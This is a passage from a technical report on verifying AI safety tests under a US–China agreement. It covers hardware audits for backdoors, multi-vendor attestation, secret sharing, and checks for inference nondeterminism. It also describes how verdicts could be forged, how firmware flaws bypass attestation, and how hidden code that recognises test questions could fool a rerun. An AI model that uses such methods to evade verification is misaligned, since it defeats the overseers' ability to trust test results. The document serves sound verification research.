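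The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser later built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Nobody could have sabotaged it back then with this use in mind, and it has only about 3,500 transistors. An advanced chip can have more than 100 million per square millimetre, according to StatNano's *New X-Ray World Record*. A 6502 could never run a language model, but the same reasoning supports using a very simple chip to sign the verdict.

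The reviews of Intel's TDX are the closest precedent in technology, though the reviewers were Intel's business partners. For the first review (Google Project Zero, 2023), Intel gave Google's researchers the source code before release. The review took nine months and considered 81 possible lines of attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. The researchers confirmed ten vulnerabilities, which Intel dealt with before the product went on sale. Intel then published the code.

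The next version, TDX 1.5, added 34,862 lines of code, partly to let a running virtual machine move to another server. A four-month review by Microsoft and Intel listed six vulnerabilities. Google then examined the same version for five months in 2025, this time with a machine to test attacks on. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes five more vulnerabilities, all since fixed by Intel, including one that let the host take over a protected virtual machine completely. Google also reported 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026).

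In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced further flaws in the TDX firmware. Some could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Even after three friendly reviews, therefore, a verifier still had to watch the firmware for new flaws.

Swidowski and colleagues also had no access to the source code of MCHECK, a closed Intel program that checks the processor's configuration before TDX starts. Their review excluded the program that signs the attestation reports, as well as attacks that observe which parts of memory a virtual machine uses. A Chinese verifier would want all three included. Google could accept these gaps because it wanted TDX to work and had no reason to think Intel was trying to deceive it.

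### What each side would reveal, and whether the law allows it

A full audit would expose the vendor's secrets more than the developers'. Photographs good enough to reveal a hidden circuit also reveal how the rest of the chip works. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) describes a German institute that analyses chip layouts to help companies prove that a competitor has infringed their patents. A dishonest auditor could use the same skills to copy a design.

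*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, so disclosing it might do less harm than it seems. This is unlikely to reassure NVIDIA. The chip's manufacturer would also have to agree, because the layout reveals details of its process. For NVIDIA's most advanced chips, the manufacturer is usually TSMC in Taiwan, where Chinese government inspectors would be unwelcome.

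The developers could limit the disclosure by doing the comparison in a jointly guarded room. The vendor's staff would operate the microscope while both sides watched, and a computer with no network connection would compare the pictures with the layout. The auditors would see only the cells that didn't match, and on the 28-nanometre test chip, false alarms made up about 0.02% of all cells. Both sides would have to trust that computer, so it should be a simple one that they have bought and checked together.

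Auditors may also find flaws that their own government would like to exploit. A Chinese engineer who found a flaw in TDX, or an American who found one in Huawei's Ascend, might report it to an intelligence service instead of the vendor. Having both teams work on the same files and log their findings together would make this harder, but an engineer could still remember a flaw and pass it on later.

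US export law is a serious obstacle to a Chinese audit of an American chip. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the person only looks at it in the United States. NVIDIA would therefore need a licence to show Chinese auditors the design of an advanced accelerator. The US government would be unlikely to grant one unless it had joined the agreement itself.

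The law is less of an obstacle when an American laboratory audits a Chinese chip. In its 2025 guidance on Ascend chips, the Commerce Department said it did not intend to punish companies for obtaining one solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to determine what the chip can do. An American laboratory might therefore be able to take one apart, though it should ask whether a search for backdoors counts as such analysis. Huawei would still have to supply the design files, and China's export-control law, in force since December 2020, lets Beijing forbid that.

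Published designs largely avoid the problem, because US export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain freely. The two developers could start with a small open security chip made on an older production line whose process files are also public. They could photograph the whole chip in days or weeks, and neither would need its rival's government to approve the release of a secret design.

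## Requiring several roots of trust at once

Joint audits suit a small signing chip much better than an accelerator, so the safety test will probably run on hardware that one side can't fully inspect. The two developers could run it on both an American and a Chinese machine and accept only what both report, instead of agreeing on one vendor. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) argues more generally that designers should divide trust among different types of secure hardware, because a single exploit can compromise an entire application if it runs inside only one type.

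### Two reports on the same test

Suppose the US developer is the prover. The developers install one server with Intel and NVIDIA chips and another with Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend chips. Each server receives the committed weights and the same questions, scores the answers and signs a verdict. The Chinese developer accepts the result only if both servers report a pass, so a forger would need signing keys from vendors in two rival countries.

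The developers also have to decide what happens when the two servers' verdicts differ. If one fail were enough to block a release, a dishonest Chinese vendor could veto any American model. The developers could instead treat a fail as final only when both servers report it, and open the sealed answers if the servers disagree.

A second machine makes forgery harder but increases some other risks. For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone can falsify a given machine's report, a 10% chance that a given machine leaks a secret it holds, and a 5% chance that a given vendor refuses service. If the two machines fail independently, then

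P(both reports false) = 0.1² = 1%

P(at least one machine leaks) = 1 − 0.9² = 19%

P(at least one vendor refuses) = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The table applies the same invented percentages to other rules. The leak column assumes that every machine holds the full secret.

| Reports needed for a pass | Forged pass | Leak | Scheme stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine only | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two | 19% | 19% | 0.25% |
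| Both of two | 1% | 19% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 27.1% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

Accepting a result when any two of three reports agree is a good compromise between the risk of forgery and the risk of stoppages, but the third vendor has to come from outside the United States and China. If it were American, two vendors under the same government could get a false result accepted even if the Chinese machine's report contradicted it.

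The higher leak risk matters most for the weights, because nobody can undo a theft. A jointly guarded room would reduce the risk for both machines. If it brought the chance of a leak down to 1% per machine, the chance that at least one of the two leaks would be about 2%.

### Splitting a secret between vendors

The developers could avoid giving any machine the full secret. In the usual method, *Shamir's secret sharing*, each machine gets one point on a line. To let any two of three machines recover the number 7, choose a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

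y = 7 + 4x

and give the machines its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7. A single point reveals nothing, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems keep only remainders after division by a large prime, and use curves when recovery should take more than two shares.

The machines can also refresh their shares without changing the secret. Adding 3x to the line gives new shares of 14, 21 and 28, and the line still crosses the axis at 7. An attacker who stole the first machine's old share (11) and later the second machine's new one (21) would calculate a secret of 1 instead of 7. The attacker therefore has to steal enough shares between two refreshes.

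In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system on machines with Intel's SGX and TDX and Hygon's CSV. The system removes machines whose vendor has declared their firmware vulnerable and refreshes the shares when the membership changes. A mixed group of seven machines handled 20,700 write requests per second, compared with 14,400 for seven SGX machines and 33,500 for seven TDX machines. Mixing American and Chinese processors is therefore practical for storing secrets.

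However, Intel designed three of the four machines in the smaller group, where any two shares recover the secret, and five of the seven in the larger group, where any three do. Intel's machines could therefore recover the secret on their own in both groups, which Hygon's could not do in either. Xu and colleagues count SGX and TDX as separate types of hardware, which makes sense against an outsider looking for bugs but not for a verifier that distrusts Intel.

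If two rival countries hold all the shares of a secret, then whatever the numbers, either one country can recover it alone or each can block the other from recovering it. Suppose A American machines and C Chinese machines hold one share each, and recovery takes k shares. To stop either country from recovering the secret alone, both A and C must be smaller than k. But then if either country withdraws its machines, too few shares remain to recover the secret. Adding machines from a third country would avoid this.

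Splitting works well for stored secrets. The developers could divide the key to the encrypted weights between an American and a Chinese chip until the test begins. During the test, however, the machine running the model needs the weights. *Multi-party computation* lets machines calculate directly with shares, but they must exchange messages for every round of multiplications. Xu and colleagues report that their system adds at most 18% to the running time of multi-party computation, which is already far slower than ordinary computing. None of their test tasks was a language model.

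The US developer could also put half of the model's layers on each machine, so that each vendor's chips would hold only half of the weights. But neither machine could check the other's half, and a false calculation in either could change the verdict. With the illustrative figures, the chance of a forged pass would rise from 1% to 19%.

### Signal's three-vendor service

The messaging app Signal has used secret splitting on a large scale. Its Secure Value Recovery service lets people who lose their phones recover account data with a PIN. A PIN is short enough to guess, so the service uses protected hardware to limit the number of attempts. Connell, Fang and colleagues describe the third version, SVR3, in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*. It divided each secret among Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's cloud and Amazon's Nitro enclaves.

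An attacker had to break all three to get the secret, but a user also needed all three to recover it, which raised the risk of stoppages. Signal accepted that risk because it would rather lose a secret than leak it. A user's phone also keeps a copy, so most users could make a new backup if one of the three failed. The US developer could likewise fall back on its own copy of the weights. SVR3's servers cost only a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery took about a third of a second.

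Signal has since withdrawn SVR3. According to Signal's *Releases*, the company added support for production SVR3 enclaves to its software library in version 0.49.0, in mid-2024. In January 2025 it deleted a "deprecated" SVR3 field from its server code. The messaging company Beeper's *Releases* reproduces the notes for the library's March 2025 version, which include the line "Completely remove SVR3 support" but no reason.

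Notes kept by Beeper show that Signal was still updating the previous version, SVR2, in early 2026. SVR2 supports only Intel's SGX, according to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3*, so Signal appears to have returned to one vendor for account recovery. Signal has also built a service for message backups, which *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups* (Connell, 2026) describes as a new deployment of the existing recovery system.

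The two developers can no longer point to SVR3 as a system in current use, though Signal's move away from it doesn't show that secret splitting failed technically. SVR3 was also a poor model for rivals in that Intel, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, so the US government could give orders to every company involved. Splitting secrets among them helps against hackers and dishonest cloud staff, but a Chinese verifier would see a single point of failure.

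### Repeating a sample on the other side's chips

Running the whole test twice takes a lot of computation if the model reasons at length before answering. The US developer could run it once on an American machine and commit to every answer, and a Chinese machine could then repeat a random sample. As with the other spot checks, repeating about 300 answers would probably expose a 1% rate of false ones. Sampling reduces the second machine's workload but not the risk of leaking the model's weights, because the machine needs them to check even one answer.

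Honest machines can disagree, because rounding depends on the order of additions. If a chip keeps three significant digits, then

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, the chip rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and in the second it rounds 100.8 up to 101. The order of the additions depends on the chip's design, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on that one.

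*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most likely token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises a comparison of 12 set-ups, in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The reasoning models' answers diverged within about the first 100 tokens on almost every problem.

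*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results were several times less stable in BF16, a common number format, than in FP16, which keeps more digits. Two rivals that compared answers word for word would therefore often falsely accuse each other of cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by not generating the answer again. The verifier feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token it would have chosen after the same preceding text. Both sides use the same random seed, so they make the same random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match. For the rest, the verifier calculates

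d = z(own token) − z(claimed token)

where z is the score its copy gives each token after adding the shared randomness. If the two tokens were nearly tied, d is small and rounding could explain the difference. If d is large, the answer probably came from a different model or different settings.

To set a tolerance, the developers would run the agreed model honestly on every accepted type of machine and average d over batches of tokens. They would then choose a limit that honest batches rarely exceed. Karvonen and colleagues could detect four-bit compression of a model's weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But when they pooled results from two NVIDIA chips, the A100 and the H200, the honest range for one Qwen model widened, which made a slight increase in the randomness of its answers harder to detect. Adding Huawei's Ascend could widen the range further, so the developers would have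 to measure its effect.

They should do the honest runs together and fix the limit before the test. Otherwise, the prover could contribute unusually erratic runs to raise the limit. The limit also has to allow for the number of checks. If 1% of honest answers exceed it, 300 checks have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. If only 0.01% exceed it, the chance is 3%.

The developers might eventually not need a tolerance. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, software that makes a model's main calculations bit-for-bit identical across different generations of graphics processor. An earlier method produced identical results only between devices of the same type, and slowed the multiplications by about 20%.

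*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) uses whole numbers instead, because their sums don't depend on the order of addition. It allows only powers of two as scaling factors, which removes another source of rounding differences. It also points out that two programs can each give the same result every time and still disagree with each other. Someone would therefore have to test any such method on Ascend before the developers relied on it.

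Identical results from two machines don't rule out deception. For example, hidden code that recognises test questions would behave the same way on both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open research problem.

### Whether the machines would fail independently

The 1% chance of a forged pass depends on the two machines failing for unrelated reasons. Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different types of hardware are uncorrelated, and Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to break several types during the same period. If three percentage points of each machine's 10% chance of failure come from a flaw they share, the chance that both fail rises to about 3.5%.

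TEE.fail gives good reason to worry that one attack could defeat several roots of trust. Schneier notes that it defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes TEE.fail and two earlier attacks to *deterministic encryption*, in which the same data and key always produce the same ciphertext. According to Intel, the researchers could build a dictionary for translating ciphertext back into data. Hygon's use of a Chinese cipher wouldn't prevent this if its memory encryption is also deterministic. The developers should ask Hygon and Huawei whether their memory encryption is deterministic, then test the chips.

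Two vendors' chips can also share a flaw if one vendor licensed its design to the other. AMD and Hygon make a poor pair for this reason, since Hygon's processors are based on a design licensed from AMD. Intel's processors and Huawei's Kunpeng have less in common. Jintide doesn't count as a second root alongside Intel, because its main processor is Intel's.

A factory that works for two vendors could alter the chips of both. TSMC makes AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's most advanced accelerators, so requiring reports from both gives no protection against tampering by TSMC. An American chip and a Chinese one are more likely to come from different factories. However, Huawei has reportedly obtained some TSMC-made silicon through an intermediary, so the developers should find out where each chip was made.

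A failure shared by all the platforms is most likely to come from the software. Signal used the same enclave code for all three types of hardware in SVR3. If two servers run the same test program and a bug makes it pass every model, both will sign the same wrong verdict. To avoid this, the two developers could each write a scoring program from a common specification and investigate any difference in the results. Each would also need a reproducible build for every platform. Signal achieved this for Intel and Amazon but not for AMD, so it published the whole AMD disk image instead.

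The two servers also need joint guards, or at least separate holders, because the US developer could attack both with similar equipment if it alone held them.

### Choosing a combination for each claim

| Claim | Suitable combination | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed the test | Matching reports from an American and a Chinese machine | The weights are on two machines |
| The weights and questions stayed secret | One jointly guarded machine, with the decryption key split until the test | Only one country's vendors vouch for the verdict |
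| The record of the verdict is genuine | Signatures from any two of three small chips | One chip has to come from a third country |
| Declared work happened as described | A random sample repeated on the other side's chips | Small deviations can hide within the tolerance |
| The developer declared all its work | No combination of reports | Requires power readings, cable taps or other outside evidence |

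For a release test, matching reports are worth the extra leak risk if both servers are in a jointly guarded room. If the US developer won't put its best model on Huawei's chips, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the second machine. The American server would run the test and sign the answers. The Chinese developer would reveal 300 randomly chosen questions only after the answers were signed, and the US developer would then prove on its own computers that the committed weights produce those 300 answers.

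The weights would never be on a Chinese chip, and the other questions would stay secret. A forger with Intel's and NVIDIA's keys would still have to break the mathematics behind the proof system. The server would have to run the same whole-number version of the model as the proof system.
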